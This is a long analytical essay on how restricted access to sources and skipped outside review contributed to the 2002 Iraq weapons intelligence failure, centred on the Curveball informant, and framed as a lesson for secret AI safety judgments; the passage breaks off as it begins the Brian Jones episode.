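# Restricted access and missing outside review in the Iraq weapons intelligence failure, and what they imply for secret judgments about AI safety

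## The October 2002 estimate and the inquiries that followed

In October 2002, less than six months before the United States invaded Iraq, the American intelligence agencies jointly completed a secret National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of paper they write. The estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, American-led search teams concluded that Iraq had neither the weapons nor active programmes to make them.

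Two official inquiries then reviewed the files. The Senate Intelligence Committee published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, presented its conclusions in a *List of Findings and Recommendations* (2005). AI developers and the public bodies that test their models now also make safety judgments on evidence that few outsiders are allowed to see. The Iraq inquiries describe in detail how experts working under such conditions went wrong.

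### How the agencies normally write an estimate

An estimate gives the collective view of the intelligence agencies on one question of national security. In 2002 it formally belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence, George Tenet, who ran the CIA and headed the wider group of agencies. The heads of the other agencies could argue with him but could not outvote him. An agency that still disagreed could record a dissent in the estimate as a footnote or an alternative view.

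The Senate Intelligence Committee described how an estimate is usually produced. Members of Congress, executive officials and military commanders can request one. The National Intelligence Council, a staff that serves the Director, first lists the questions to answer. One of its national intelligence officers, each of whom covers a region or a subject, then takes charge of the draft. Specialists from the agencies send comments and meet to argue over the text, and anyone who fails to persuade the others may write a dissenting footnote.

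The final draft usually goes to colleagues elsewhere in the agencies and to a panel of outside experts, whose views the estimate summarizes. This step comes closest to outside review, meaning examination of a judgment by people who neither produced it nor answer to those who did. The agency heads then meet as the National Foreign Intelligence Board and typically approve the text on the day they receive it.

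Five of the bodies on that board matter most here. The CIA writes mainly for the White House, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) writes mainly for the Secretary of Defense. The State Department has the Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), and the Energy Department has an intelligence office with nuclear specialists. Air Force intelligence joins the board when a subject falls within its field, as drones did.

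### Nineteen days in September

*Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) pointed out that Congress, not the White House, asked for the Iraq estimate. Senators were about to debate whether to authorise military action, and the agencies had written no estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes as a whole. Senator Richard Durbin wrote to Tenet on 9 September 2002, and Senator Bob Graham, who then chaired the intelligence committee, wrote the next day. The officer in charge had his instructions by the morning of 12 September. Two more senators wrote on the 13th and the 17th, after work had begun.

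The agencies received a first draft on 23 September. Their analysts met for one full day on the 25th, and a second draft with their changes went out on the 26th. The board approved the estimate on 1 October, and the Council printed it the same day.

The Council's 1994 drafting guidelines allowed this pace under a "fast track" of two to three weeks, and the agencies had drafted an estimate in about half an hour during the Suez crisis of 1956. But the Council's vice chairman told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he considered anything under sixty days very fast and that three to six months was typical.

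The drafters saved time by reusing text. Four national intelligence officers divided the subject among themselves and started from papers the agencies already had. A DIA assessment from September 2002 became the basis for most of the nuclear section. The biological section came from earlier publications, two unfinished estimates and material written for Tenet's testimony to Congress. To save time, the Council also skipped the panel of outside experts.

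### How "could have" became "has"

An estimate opens with a summary called the key judgments, which is all that many policymakers read. Several of the key judgments in the 2002 estimate went well beyond what the same agencies had written over the previous four years. The table draws on the history that the Senate Intelligence Committee compiled.

| Subject | Earlier assessments | October 2002 estimate |
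|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Possible stockpiles, with production largely dormant (February 1999); a single source reported large-scale production, which the agencies could not confirm (December 2000) | Iraq "has" biological weapons; research, production and weaponisation are all active, and most elements are larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War |
| Chemical weapons | A stockpile of 100 tonnes or less; no sign of large-scale production since the Gulf War (December 2000) | Iraq "has" chemical weapons and has resumed making mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and VX; the stockpile is probably at least 100 tonnes and possibly 500, much of it added in the last year |
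| Nuclear weapons | No apparent restart of the programme (1997 to 2000); purchases suggest "possible preparation" for enriching uranium (December 2001) | Iraq began rebuilding the programme soon after UN inspectors left in December 1998 and is likely to have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 |
| Drones | Larger aircraft, converted from jets, probably meant to deliver biological agents against neighbours and US forces in the Gulf | Small and medium drones, also "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents", which could threaten the United States itself from close by |

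The committee called the move from "could have" to "has" the starkest change in the biological section. That contrast slightly overstates the change, because in December 2000 the agencies had already written, as one of their main judgments, that Iraq "retains stockpiles of chemical and biological agents and munitions". But they had qualified that judgment with admissions of what they could not confirm, and most of those admissions were gone by 2002.

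New reporting explains part of the change in the agencies' assessment of Iraq's biological weapons. An Iraqi informant codenamed Curveball had described factories on trucks and rail cars, and he supplied most of the detail about them. In December 2000 the agencies wrote that Iraq "can" produce biological agents in mobile plants, but in 2002 they wrote that it already had such plants.

The chemical judgment, by contrast, grew from a chain of inferences. In the spring and summer of 2002, analysts studying images of munitions depots saw a tanker truck of a type that Iraq had once used for decontamination, and inferred that Iraq might be moving chemical munitions. If it was, they reasoned, it must have made fresh agent to fill them, so its stockpile must have grown. But the truck could equally have been there in case of fire. The committee called this kind of reasoning "layering", which means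 building one judgment on another without carrying the earlier uncertainty forward. The Commission also pointed out that the United States had been collecting more images of these sites, so the apparent rise in activity may have come from looking more often.

In 2001 the CIA learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes, and it decided almost at once that they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Most agencies came to regard the tubes as compelling evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, though the Energy Department and INR did not. The evidence for the date of this supposed restart was weaker. No direct reporting showed that Saddam Hussein had decided to resume work once the inspectors left. Analysts inferred it from his known wish for a bomb and from the likelihood that he no longer expected the UN to lift sanctions.

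The unqualified statement "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" appeared only in the key judgments. The officer responsible for the chemical section told the committee's staff that he had meant it to summarize the main text, which was worded more carefully. Several analysts said afterwards that the sentence should have begun with "we judge that". The estimate did include a box grading the agencies' confidence, but it listed Iraq's possession of these weapons under high confidence, so it didn't help a doubtful reader. John McLaughlin, the acting Director in July 2004, conceded that the key judgments lacked proper qualification, though he argued, as Kerr reported, that anyone who read the whole document would find plenty to debate. The Commission was less forgiving of that defence, because the length of an estimate encourages policymakers to rely on the summary.

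According to both inquiries, very little of this came from haste. The Commission called the time pressure "unfortunate and perhaps avoidable" but concluded that it did not substantially affect the judgments. The Senate committee thought that more time might have removed some minor inaccuracies but none of the fundamental flaws. Most of the analysts its staff interviewed said their main conclusions would have been the same.

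Some analysts still thought the rush had done damage. An Energy Department analyst said that a good deal of scientific debate, which would normally run over several meetings, never took place. An analyst at INR said the group had failed to coordinate the key judgments properly. The inquiries are persuasive on the substance, since much of the text predated the September deadline. But one more round of comments on the summary might well have caught the missing "we judge" in the second sentence of the key judgments.

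### What the search found

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led task force that searched for the weapons after the invasion, published its main report in October 2004 under Charles Duelfer. It concluded that Iraq had neither produced nor possessed weapons of mass destruction for more than a decade before the war, according to the *Los Angeles Times* summary in *What other inquiries found*. It also found that Hussein intended to revive his programmes some day if the UN eased its sanctions, but had no written plan, staff or facilities in place to do so. An addendum published in April 2005 left these conclusions unchanged, according to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*.

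The agencies' one correct judgment was that Iraq was developing ballistic missiles that broke UN limits, although the Commission found that they were wrong to think it had also kept a hidden force of older Scud missiles. Some of the information that corrected their errors was available before the war. About two weeks before the invasion, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

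### What the two inquiries could see

The Senate committee began its review in June 2003. It examined whether the reporting in the agencies' files supported what the agencies had written, and left the Iraq Survey Group to determine whether the estimate was accurate. The committee's staff, many of them former intelligence analysts, tried to disregard the post-war discoveries as they read more than 30,000 pages. They also interviewed more than 200 people. In October 2003 they asked the agencies for any intelligence that contradicted the case against Iraq, and received it the following month.

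The White House refused to give the Senate Intelligence Committee the President's Daily Briefs, the short intelligence papers written for the President and a few senior officials. The committee acknowledged that without them it could not fully determine whether the agencies' judgments had reached policymakers properly. Tenet refused to hand over the successive drafts of the biological section, so the committee's staff had to reconstruct the changes in its wording from interviews and older papers. Security officers then cut parts of the committee's report before its release; PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) describes the 511-page report as partly edited for this reason.

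The committee also postponed the most contentious question, whether officials' public statements had matched the intelligence, and finished that second phase only in June 2008. According to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, the committee concluded that the intelligence of the time did not support several of the administration's specific claims about Iraqi weapons. The Heritage Foundation noted that the senators had not examined their own oversight of the agencies in the months before the war.

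President George W. Bush created the Silberman-Robb commission in February 2004 and gave it a broader subject that included al-Qaeda, Libya and several other countries. It reported on 31 March 2005 that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" on Iraqi weapons. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the commission did not examine how policymakers used the intelligence. The commission did find that the President's Daily Briefs probably conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. Together, the inquiries therefore give a detailed account of how analysts worked but a much less complete one of how the President and his advisers interpreted the intelligence.

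### Clearances and compartments

Both inquiries found that information had failed to reach people inside the agencies who could have used it. Part of the background is that governments limit which secrets their own staff can see. A security clearance is official permission to handle secret material up to a given level, granted after a background check. To see particular information, the holder must also have a "need to know", which means a job that requires it.

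Compartmentation limits secret information to a named list of people, so even others with a clearance cannot see it. Its usual purpose is to protect sources, since an informant is safer when fewer people know who he is. But it also means an analyst may have to weigh an informant's reports while knowing very little about him.

Information can stay within a small group even without a formal compartment. On 17 June 2003, CIA analysts told Tenet in a memorandum that they no longer saw enough evidence to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad, but the CIA did not send the memorandum to anyone else. The Commission found that before the war, intelligence collectors and analysts each had relevant information that the other group never received. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the CIA had withheld important information about Curveball's reliability from many analysts who had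 a need to know it.

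## The Curveball reports and who knew of the doubts

Curveball was a source for German intelligence and never worked for the Americans, who took four years to get permission to question him. He arrived in Munich from North Africa in November 1999 and applied for asylum, which brought him to the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), Germany's foreign intelligence service. He told its officers that he was a chemical engineer and had helped build biological weapons factories on trailers. In *The Record on Curveball*, Prados (2007) collected the declassified papers on the case and gave his name as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, which CBS News had broadcast the day before.

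His story was detailed. According to the Iraq Survey Group's summary (2004), he said Iraq had built seven mobile plants, three of which had begun making biological agent, and he identified the six sites where they stood. He named engineers who had worked on them and claimed he was present when an accident at one plant killed twelve technicians in 1998. A CIA analyst saw nothing obviously wrong with the story, since putting the plants on wheels was a logical way for Iraq to evade UN inspectors.

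### Two translations and no check

Curveball spoke to the Germans in English and Arabic, and the BND recorded his answers in German. The Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the DIA that gathers intelligence from human sources, then translated these records into English and sent them to analysts across the government. A CIA analyst told the Senate committee that this process had caused some misunderstandings. The Americans could not check for more misunderstandings because they had no transcripts. As late as 24 January 2003, the CIA was asking the BND for its officers' questions and Curveball's answers.

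The two inquiries count Curveball's reports differently. The Commission cited almost 100 reports about mobile facilities, sent out between January 2000 and September 2001. The Senate committee wrote in its chapter on biological weapons that it had received 112 reports from his debriefings, but in its chapter on Powell's speech it gave the figure as 95 and did not explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that 112 covers everything he told the Germans, while 95, like the Commission's figure, covers only the reports about the mobile plants.

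The Defense HUMINT Service did not try to find out whether Curveball was telling the truth. Source validation means checking who an informant is, what he could know and whether he is honest. A service official told the Commission's staff that the service was just a "conduit" and that analysts validated a source by finding his information credible. But analysts could test only whether the story was consistent and technically possible. Officers who run informants are needed to establish whether a man held the job he claims, what he wants and whether a hostile government controls him. The CIA's own officers routinely attempt this even with informants they cannot meet. The Senate committee found that the service had kept to "a largely administrative role" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2004) and that there were serious lapses in its handling of Curveball. The Commission called the service's inaction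 a major failure.

Analysts elsewhere in the DIA wrote in an evaluation of the reports that the material appeared to be of major significance, but that inconsistencies compromised its value for the time being. When the committee's staff asked about this evaluation, the Defense HUMINT officer responsible for the reports could not remember it or say whether anyone had followed up on the inconsistencies.

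In December 2003 the same officer also sent the committee a paper stating that Curveball had never claimed his project produced biological agents, which would have removed the main support for the estimate's claim about mobile plants. The service withdrew the statement about a month later, and the officer said he had misread some of the reports in his haste.

### Doubts before the estimate

The only American official who met Curveball before the invasion was a Defense Department specialist on loan to the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which recruits and runs informants. In May 2000 he took part in a medical evaluation meant to show whether Curveball had ever been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The results were inconclusive, but two things bothered the specialist. Curveball spoke excellent English, although one reason the Germans had given for not letting Americans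 see him was that he didn't speak it. Curveball also had a bad hangover, even though he knew he had an appointment that morning.

The specialist passed on his impressions informally. The CIA's biological weapons analysts knew that he suspected Curveball had a drinking problem, but their counterpart at the State Department's INR told the Senate committee that he had never heard of it.

More warnings reached the CIA over the next two years. In early 2001 the Germans described Curveball as "out of control" and could not find him. The CIA's main analyst on Iraqi biological weapons learned of this through contacts in the operations division that received the messages, but the CIA did not share the messages with analysts at other agencies. In April 2002 a second foreign service, which also received his reports, told the CIA that it believed much of what he said but was not convinced that he was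 wholly reliable. It added that some of his behaviour was typical of people it would normally judge to be fabricators. The CIA's analysts also saw that message.

Curveball said that trailers drove in and out of a site at Djerf al-Naddaf, south-east of Baghdad. In 2001, two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the trailers' path. The analysts set the discrepancy aside because they could not reconcile it with the rest of his account, which seemed plausible. They speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive American satellites.

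The Commission judged that the early signs pointed to unstable behaviour more than to a lack of credibility. That is a reasonable defence for the drinking, since a source who drinks may still be telling the truth, but it does not explain the wall. The Commission concluded that the analysts should have treated Curveball's information with more scepticism and conveyed that scepticism in the estimate, and that they had become too attached to a source who supported what they already assumed.

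### From a single source to "multiple sources"

In December 2000 the agencies still attributed their new information to a single source. In October 2001 CIA analysts wrote, again from Curveball's reports, that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. He had stopped providing new information that September, according to *CURVEBALL* (2005), a memorandum by the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. In July 2002 the CIA attributed its information about the mobile plants to "defectors", and three months later the estimate attributed it to "multiple" sources.

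There were four informants in all, but their contributions were very unequal.

| Informant | Reports on mobile units | What he described | What happened to his reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | Seven plants for making biological agents | The CIA and DIA recalled them in 2004 |
| Another asylum seeker | One, June 2001 | Plants on trailers at an armaments factory | He contradicted his own story in October 2003, but nobody recalled the report |
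| An Iraqi major, introduced by the exile group the Iraqi National Congress | One, March 2002 | Mobile research laboratories, not production plants | The DIA issued a warning in May 2002 but left the report in circulation |
| A fourth informant | One by the Commission's count; the Senate committee received eight | Units on trucks and railway cars | Security officers cut most of the details from both inquiries' reports |

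The estimate's text did not cite the other asylum seeker, and the major had said nothing about production. An INR analyst told the Senate committee that without Curveball one could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile programme and was trying to buy components for it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, the Commission found that Curveball had influenced assessments even in areas where he claimed no inside knowledge.

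The estimate's readers had little chance of discovering this. The estimate described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies deemed "credible". The Commission found that the word apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, whereas an ordinary reader would take it to mean that he was reliable. The estimate did not mention that no American had been allowed to question him about his claims, or that the Germans found him hard to handle. The Senate committee concluded that the statement about mobile plants overstated the reporting and hid its uncertainties, and the Commission concluded that the estimate failed to convey the agencies' "near-total reliance" on one man.

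### What the satellite images confirmed

Analysts looked for corroboration and believed that satellite images supplied it. Image specialists used Curveball's descriptions to find the sites where he said the seven plants were. The buildings there appeared suitable for trailers like those he described. A CIA analyst told the Senate committee that this "looked like more corroboration to us at the time", but admitted in the same interview that the images showed no sign of the plants themselves.

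The images therefore confirmed that Curveball knew certain buildings, but did not confirm his claims about what was in them. Anyone who had worked at or visited the sites could have described them just as well. The estimate said that Iraq had most likely moved the plants since he defected, so the empty sites did not count against him. A CIA memorandum for a senior policymaker similarly said that the UN inspectors' years of fruitless searches showed that the plants were well hidden. The Commission remarked that the analysts seemed never to have considered that the searches might have failed because there was nothing to find.

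Other supporting evidence had a similar weakness. In late 1995, two handwritten notes came to light on the letterhead of Iraq's military industry. Analysts took them to show that Iraq had been considering mobile fermentation, but the notes were undated and didn't show that Iraq had completed such a project. American contractors had also tested the design that Curveball described. Leitenberg's *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity* highlighted the result recorded in a CIA memorandum of December 2002: "it works". The test showed that such a plant could be built, but not whether Iraq had built one.

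### The major and the fabrication notice

The case of the third informant in the table, an Iraqi major, shows that even a formal warning could fail. He defected in late 2001, and representatives of the Iraqi National Congress in Washington brought him to the DIA in February 2002. A DIA officer who questioned him thought that some of his information was accurate, but that much of it was embellished and that someone had coached him. The report that went out in March left out both suspicions. It described him as a new source "who is considered reliable" and noted that he had passed a lie-detector test.

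The Defense HUMINT Service broke off contact with the major after four meetings. In May 2002 the DIA issued a fabrication notice, an official warning that an informant is believed to have invented his reports. The notice described his information as unreliable and in some instances "pure fabrication". In July the national intelligence officer for the Near East told a senior State Department official about the doubts. But that same month analysts began using the major's story again, and in October they cited him by name in the estimate.

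The cause was partly clerical. The service had sent out the notice as a separate document, without recalling the March report or attaching the notice to it in the computer system. An analyst who found the report therefore had to remember the notice and recognise that it applied to this informant, whose identity was not always obvious from the text. The Commission found the same failure in February 2003, when the major's claims went into Powell's speech.

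### The European division and the CIA's leadership

The most serious doubts about Curveball came from the CIA's European division, which dealt with the BND. Its chief, Tyler Drumheller, said he had lunch with a BND representative in late September or early October 2002 and asked whether Americans could speak to Curveball. The representative said it would be a waste of time because Curveball was crazy and had suffered a nervous breakdown. He added that Curveball might be a fabricator, and warned that the BND would deny all of this in public. Drumheller said he passed this on to the head of operations, his own staff and the CIA's weapons analysts, but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed the agency had other sources.

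According to Prados, Tenet wrote in his memoir that the German representative, asked about the lunch years later, denied having called Curveball a fabricator and said he had warned only that one man's information could not be verified. In any case, the lunch came too late to make much difference to the estimate, which the agencies approved on 1 October, but it could still have affected what officials said in public over the next four months.

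On 19 December an assistant to McLaughlin, then Tenet's deputy, called a meeting to settle how far the CIA trusted Curveball. Margaret Henoch, one of Drumheller's subordinates, argued that nobody had vetted him properly. She said that his reports had improved suspiciously over time and had dwindled once he had permission to stay in Germany, and that the satellite images proved only that he had been to the sites. A CIA biological weapons analyst answered that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another informant. The analyst also questioned whether Henoch knew the reporting well enough to judge it.

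The analyst won the argument. McLaughlin's assistant considered her the master of the case, although he recognised that without Curveball the agency had one other human source "but not much more". The next day he drafted a memorandum that listed the reasons for believing Curveball and acknowledged that legitimate questions remained. He mentioned only near the end that the Germans might be lowering their own opinion of Curveball.

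Henoch said she and Drumheller also took their concerns to James Pavitt, the CIA's head of operations, around this time. By her account, Pavitt told her she was not qualified to judge Curveball and that analysts should do it. Pavitt did not recall the meeting but said he would have agreed with that view. So Pavitt took much the same position as the Defense HUMINT Service, which left the operational checks undone.

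The Germans' official position gave the doubters little help. On 20 December the BND again refused direct access to Curveball but agreed that the United States could use the information publicly if it protected the source. A letter from the BND's president came with a cable to CIA headquarters, but Tenet wrote that he never saw the letter and heard only that the Germans had cleared the material for use. In late January the CIA's station in Germany cautioned that nobody had been able to verify the reporting. Drumheller's division told McLaughlin's assistant that the Germans could not vouch for it and feared that Curveball had no direct access to what he described.

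Accounts of what happened next conflict sharply. Drumheller told the Commission that he crossed out the Curveball material in a draft of Powell's speech, then told McLaughlin in person that Curveball might be a fabricator. He recalled McLaughlin replying, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." He also said that he raised the problem with Tenet by telephone late on the night before the speech, and that Tenet, who was exhausted, answered "yeah, yeah".

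Tenet agreed that he had called Drumheller, but said that the call was earlier in the evening, that he had wanted only a telephone number, and that they had not discussed Curveball. On 1 April 2005, the day after the Commission published its report, McLaughlin issued a statement saying that he had "absolutely no recall" of the meeting and could find no trace of it in his calendar. He remembered being assured that the source had produced almost a hundred reports, that a laboratory had judged his designs workable, and that four intelligence services had found his reporting credible at a conference in 2001. He also took the BND's permission to cite the material as a sign that the BND had confidence in it.

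McLaughlin's best argument is that if a German official had called Curveball a possible fabricator, the officers who knew it should have issued a formal notice at once and withdrawn some or all of the reports. Nobody did, and nobody objected during months of briefings based on the same material. The surviving e-mails partly support him. Before the December meeting, Henoch wrote only that Curveball had been "embellishing, a bit" when he needed help with resettlement, which is a much weaker charge than fabrication.

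The evidence nevertheless favors Drumheller on whether he raised an alarm at all. Henoch and Pavitt both remembered him telling them around that time about the conversation with McLaughlin. Another operations officer recalled Drumheller complaining that the Germans considered Curveball a "flake", and said he had sent a summary to one of McLaughlin's aides. *Intelligence report sparks CIA feud* (Lawrence Journal-World, 2005) reported that the former head of operations also insisted that debates about Curveball had raged inside the agency.

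The Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts about Curveball in some form, but less sure that he had heard the full case. It observed that the criticism became less pointed when officers wrote it down and as it moved up the chain of command. It found no evidence that the CIA's leaders had passed any of the criticism to Powell.

### Powell's speech

Starting on 29 January 2003, Powell and his staff spent several days at CIA headquarters reviewing the evidence for his address to the UN Security Council, and they removed a good deal of it. Powell told the Los Angeles Times, for *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, that Tenet and his top deputies had personally assured him the intelligence on the mobile laboratories was "solid".

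On 5 February Powell told the Council about an Iraqi chemical engineer, an "eyewitness" who had supervised one of the plants and seen the fatal accident of 1998. He cited three more informants in support, including the major. The BND officer who had supervised the case told the Los Angeles Times that he was shocked, because his service had always said the claims were unproven. Other German officials told the newspaper that Curveball's information was vague, mostly secondhand and impossible to confirm. But they said this after the war, and their service had agreed to the public use of his story.

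The specialist who had met Curveball received a draft of the biological section two or three days before the speech. On 4 February he e-mailed the deputy chief of the CIA's task force on Iraqi weapons, raising doubts about all four informants. He described Curveball's hangover and recalled that the Germans had recently been trying to find out whether Curveball was who he said he was. He asked why anyone was now relying on the other asylum seeker, whose report few people had believed when it first arrived, and he pointed out that the major had been "deemed a fabricator".

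The deputy chief invited the specialist to come and talk it over, and reminded him that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". He wrote that the people in charge were probably not very interested in whether the informant knew what he was talking about, but that he and the specialist owed somebody a sentence or two of warning if the specialist honestly had reservations. They met that evening, and the specialist remembered being told that the speech was too far along to change.

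The deputy chief gave the Senate committee a less damning explanation. He said he knew nothing of any war plans and had concluded from reading the *Washington Post* that war was coming. He had been trying to calm a friend who had made the same complaint many times and whose superiors were tired of hearing it. If he had said it was too late, he had probably meant to spare the man's feelings. He took no further action because he believed the CIA's analysts knew of the objections and would have resolved them before letting the material through. He read the word "fabricator" as exaggeration and assumed the analysts would know if a real notice existed.

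That last assumption was particularly damaging because the notice did exist. A Defense HUMINT official who knew of it attended the meetings about the speech on 2 and 3 February, but he said nothing because he had not seen the text beforehand and did not realise that the major was the source under discussion. The specialist had made the connection, but he was not at the meetings and his e-mail went no further than the task force.

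Tenet told the Senate committee that the specialist's concerns should have been "on the table" but were not. The committee concluded that the CIA should have alerted Powell to the problems with the biological sources. It also found a separate dispute within the agency responsible for satellite images. Powell displayed a picture of trucks at a vaccine institute near Baghdad and said such activity was almost unheard of there. Several of the agency's analysts thought it was routine, but they had no procedure for getting an independent review, and nobody outside the agency learned of the disagreement.

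Some of Powell's other claims were stronger than the intelligence behind them. He said Iraq had moved chemical weapons through a depot at al-Musayyib for at least three years, although the reporting showed only possible movements in spring 2002. He said the topsoil there had been scraped to remove chemical traces, but the image analysts had noted that soldiers commonly scrape topsoil at ammunition depots to prevent fires. The committee concluded that much of the material the CIA had supplied or cleared for the speech was "overstated, misleading, or incorrect".

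### The collapse of the story

After the invasion, American and allied forces found two trailers that looked like the ones Curveball had described. When his handlers showed him photographs, he identified familiar components. In May 2003 the CIA and DIA published a paper presenting the trailers as mobile weapons plants. INR objected within days, according to Prados. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built the trailers to generate hydrogen.

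CIA analysts who went to Iraq that summer did the checking that nobody had done before the war. The engineers Curveball had named denied any knowledge of the project, and its supposed designers had never heard of him. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began there. Relatives said he was abroad at the time of the 1998 accident, and travel records later confirmed it. By the end of October 2003, the analysts had told the head of the Iraq Survey Group that his reporting was "all false".

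CIA managers were slower to abandon Curveball as a source. Analysts told the Commission that their superiors worried about how a retreat would look to the agency's leadership, the White House and other departments. The CIA's inspector general gave more practical reasons: managers wanted the search in Iraq to finish, they still hoped to question Curveball themselves, and their own experts disagreed. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) pointed to a passage late in the Commission's report about two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability.

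The Germans finally let CIA officers question Curveball in March 2004. The officers showed him satellite images of Djerf al-Naddaf and asked how trailers could have passed through a six-foot-high wall. He had no explanation. The CIA and the Defense HUMINT Service then recalled all his reports. The CIA suspected that he had invented the story to secure permanent asylum, and it found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress had encouraged him to do so.

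According to the *Los Angeles Times*, Curveball still insisted in 2005 that he had told the truth. In February 2011 he admitted to the *Guardian* that he had made up the mobile laboratories, and said he did it to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

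## The view that restricted access to sources caused the error

Several officials doubted Curveball before the war, but most of the analysts who relied on his story never learned of their doubts. One explanation of the whole failure is that the people who wrote the estimate could not see what the people who dealt with the informants knew. The Senate Intelligence Committee gathered most of the evidence for this explanation, but it mainly blamed poor analysis. It thought that weak information sharing, bad management and thin collection had made matters worse.

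### What analysts could not see

After questioning an informant, a CIA officer usually writes an intelligence report on what the informant said, for example about a weapons factory. The officer also writes operational cables about how they met, how the informant behaved and what he wants in return. The report goes to analysts in many agencies, but the cables normally stay inside the Directorate of Operations.

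The report also loses details about the informant before it reaches analysts. The officers who prepare it for circulation describe the informant in a short phrase, such as "considered reliable," which the DIA used for the Iraqi major. The Senate committee found that rules on protecting sources directed or encouraged these officers to leave out relevant facts about informants. Analysts had to judge an informant from that phrase and almost never saw the operational information.

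The CIA restricted some reports further by sending them to a short list of recipients or putting them in special access programmes, a formal kind of compartmentation. It also gave its own analysts "sensitive" information that it withheld from their counterparts elsewhere. Two analysts with the same clearance and subject could therefore argue about Iraq from different evidence. The committee concluded that the CIA's efforts to protect its sources on Iraqi weapons kept some of the information from those sources from reaching most analysts with a legitimate need to know.

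These restrictions later hampered the committee too. When intelligence officials handed over the restricted reports on Iraqi weapons, they warned that they could not be sure they had found them all, because searching across the separate compartments was so hard. If officials could not be sure of finding every report during a year-long Senate inquiry, the drafters of the estimate could hardly have found them all in nineteen days.

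### The CIA as competitor and gatekeeper

The committee criticized the CIA's position among the agencies most sharply. Tenet headed both the CIA and the wider intelligence community, was the President's main intelligence adviser, and had a legal duty to protect sources and methods. The CIA's analysts competed with those of the DIA, INR and the Energy Department to have their judgments accepted, and the CIA also decided how much of the evidence those competitors could read.

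The CIA also controlled much of what reached the White House. Its analysts wrote the President's Daily Briefs, and its briefers presented them and chose whether to mention that another agency disagreed. Checks inside an agency were often light. The managers who approved a paper frequently had not read the reports behind it, and they tended to edit a senior analyst's work without questioning its substance. Unless other agencies had also reviewed the paper, one person's opinion could reach the President before anyone of comparable knowledge had examined it. The committee found several cases of this.

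Unequal access also gave the CIA's analysts an answer to almost any objection. The Defense Department specialist who had met Curveball argued repeatedly with the CIA's lead analyst on Iraqi biological weapons about whether the informants were reliable. The analyst dismissed his concerns, saying that the CIA had several sources on the mobile plants and that the specialist had not seen all of their reports. The specialist could hardly rebut reports he had not read. The inquiries later found that nearly all of the detail came from Curveball, the source he was worried about.

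### The drone mapping software

The estimate's warning that Iraqi drones could threaten the United States itself was mostly a claim about what was physically possible. One small Iraqi drone could fly more than 500 kilometres and take off from the back of a truck, and a separate report indicated that Iraq might launch drones from boats. Somebody could therefore bring one within range of an American city. The only intelligence suggesting that Iraq might want to do so was that someone buying parts for the drone programme had tried to obtain route-planning software that worked only for the United States.

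The agencies first heard of the software in the summer of 2001 and paid little attention until more information arrived in May 2002. The CIA's operations officers then told the agency's own analysts about the attempted purchase but considered the matter too sensitive to report to the other agencies. Analysts elsewhere learned of it only in July or August, when the CIA telephoned them.

From August, a foreign intelligence service supplied facts suggesting that the buyer might not have known what he was ordering. He had been trying to get autopilots, and the offer had included the software. CIA analysts had this information while the agencies were negotiating the text of the estimate. They told the Senate committee that they saw two possibilities, a deliberate attempt to map the United States and a buyer's mistake. The estimate nevertheless stated that the purchase "strongly suggests" Iraq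 was looking into drone missions against the United States. The Directorate of Operations did not report the new facts to the other agencies until 18 November, almost seven weeks after the board approved the estimate.

One CIA analyst tried to soften the wording on the day of the board meeting by suggesting that "strongly" be deleted. Her supervisor passed the request to the national intelligence officer in charge, who received it only after he returned from the meeting. The officer raised it with Tenet and McLaughlin, who kept the approved text because the estimate also mentioned that the agencies were trying to learn more about the purpose of the purchase. Tenet told the committee that, once the board had finished, the request was "not good enough" for him. He also noted that the text was already milder than an earlier version, which had described some of the drones as "destined for missions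 targeted against America".

A second estimate, on unconventional threats to the United States, came out in January 2003, after the other agencies had read the November report. The majority now claimed only that the software "could support" programming a drone's autopilot for use in the United States. The DIA, the Air Force and the Army dissented even from that. They thought Iraq had wanted a general mapping capability, which did not show an intention to attack America. In October only the Air Force had dissented on drones, in a footnote about their purpose.

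The committee concluded that the missing information "may have led" some analysts to accept a position they would otherwise have opposed. The change between October and January makes that likely. But the CIA's analysts already knew of both explanations when they accepted the strong wording, so secrecy can explain why the claim met so little resistance but not why the CIA made it. Air Force analysts had never been very worried. They knew such mapping software was easy to buy with route-planning programs, and they did not believe the drones were meant for chemical or biological attack.

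### Brian Jones and the report he could not read

In Britain, officials used a secret report to overrule the government's own specialists. Brian Jones headed the branch of the Defence Intelligence Staff that analysed intelligence on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In September 2002, as the government was finishing a public dossier on Iraq's weapons, Jones and his staff objected that the dossier stated too firmly that Iraq was still producing chemical weapons. They also objected to how it presented a claim that Iraq could use such weapons within 45 minutes of an order.

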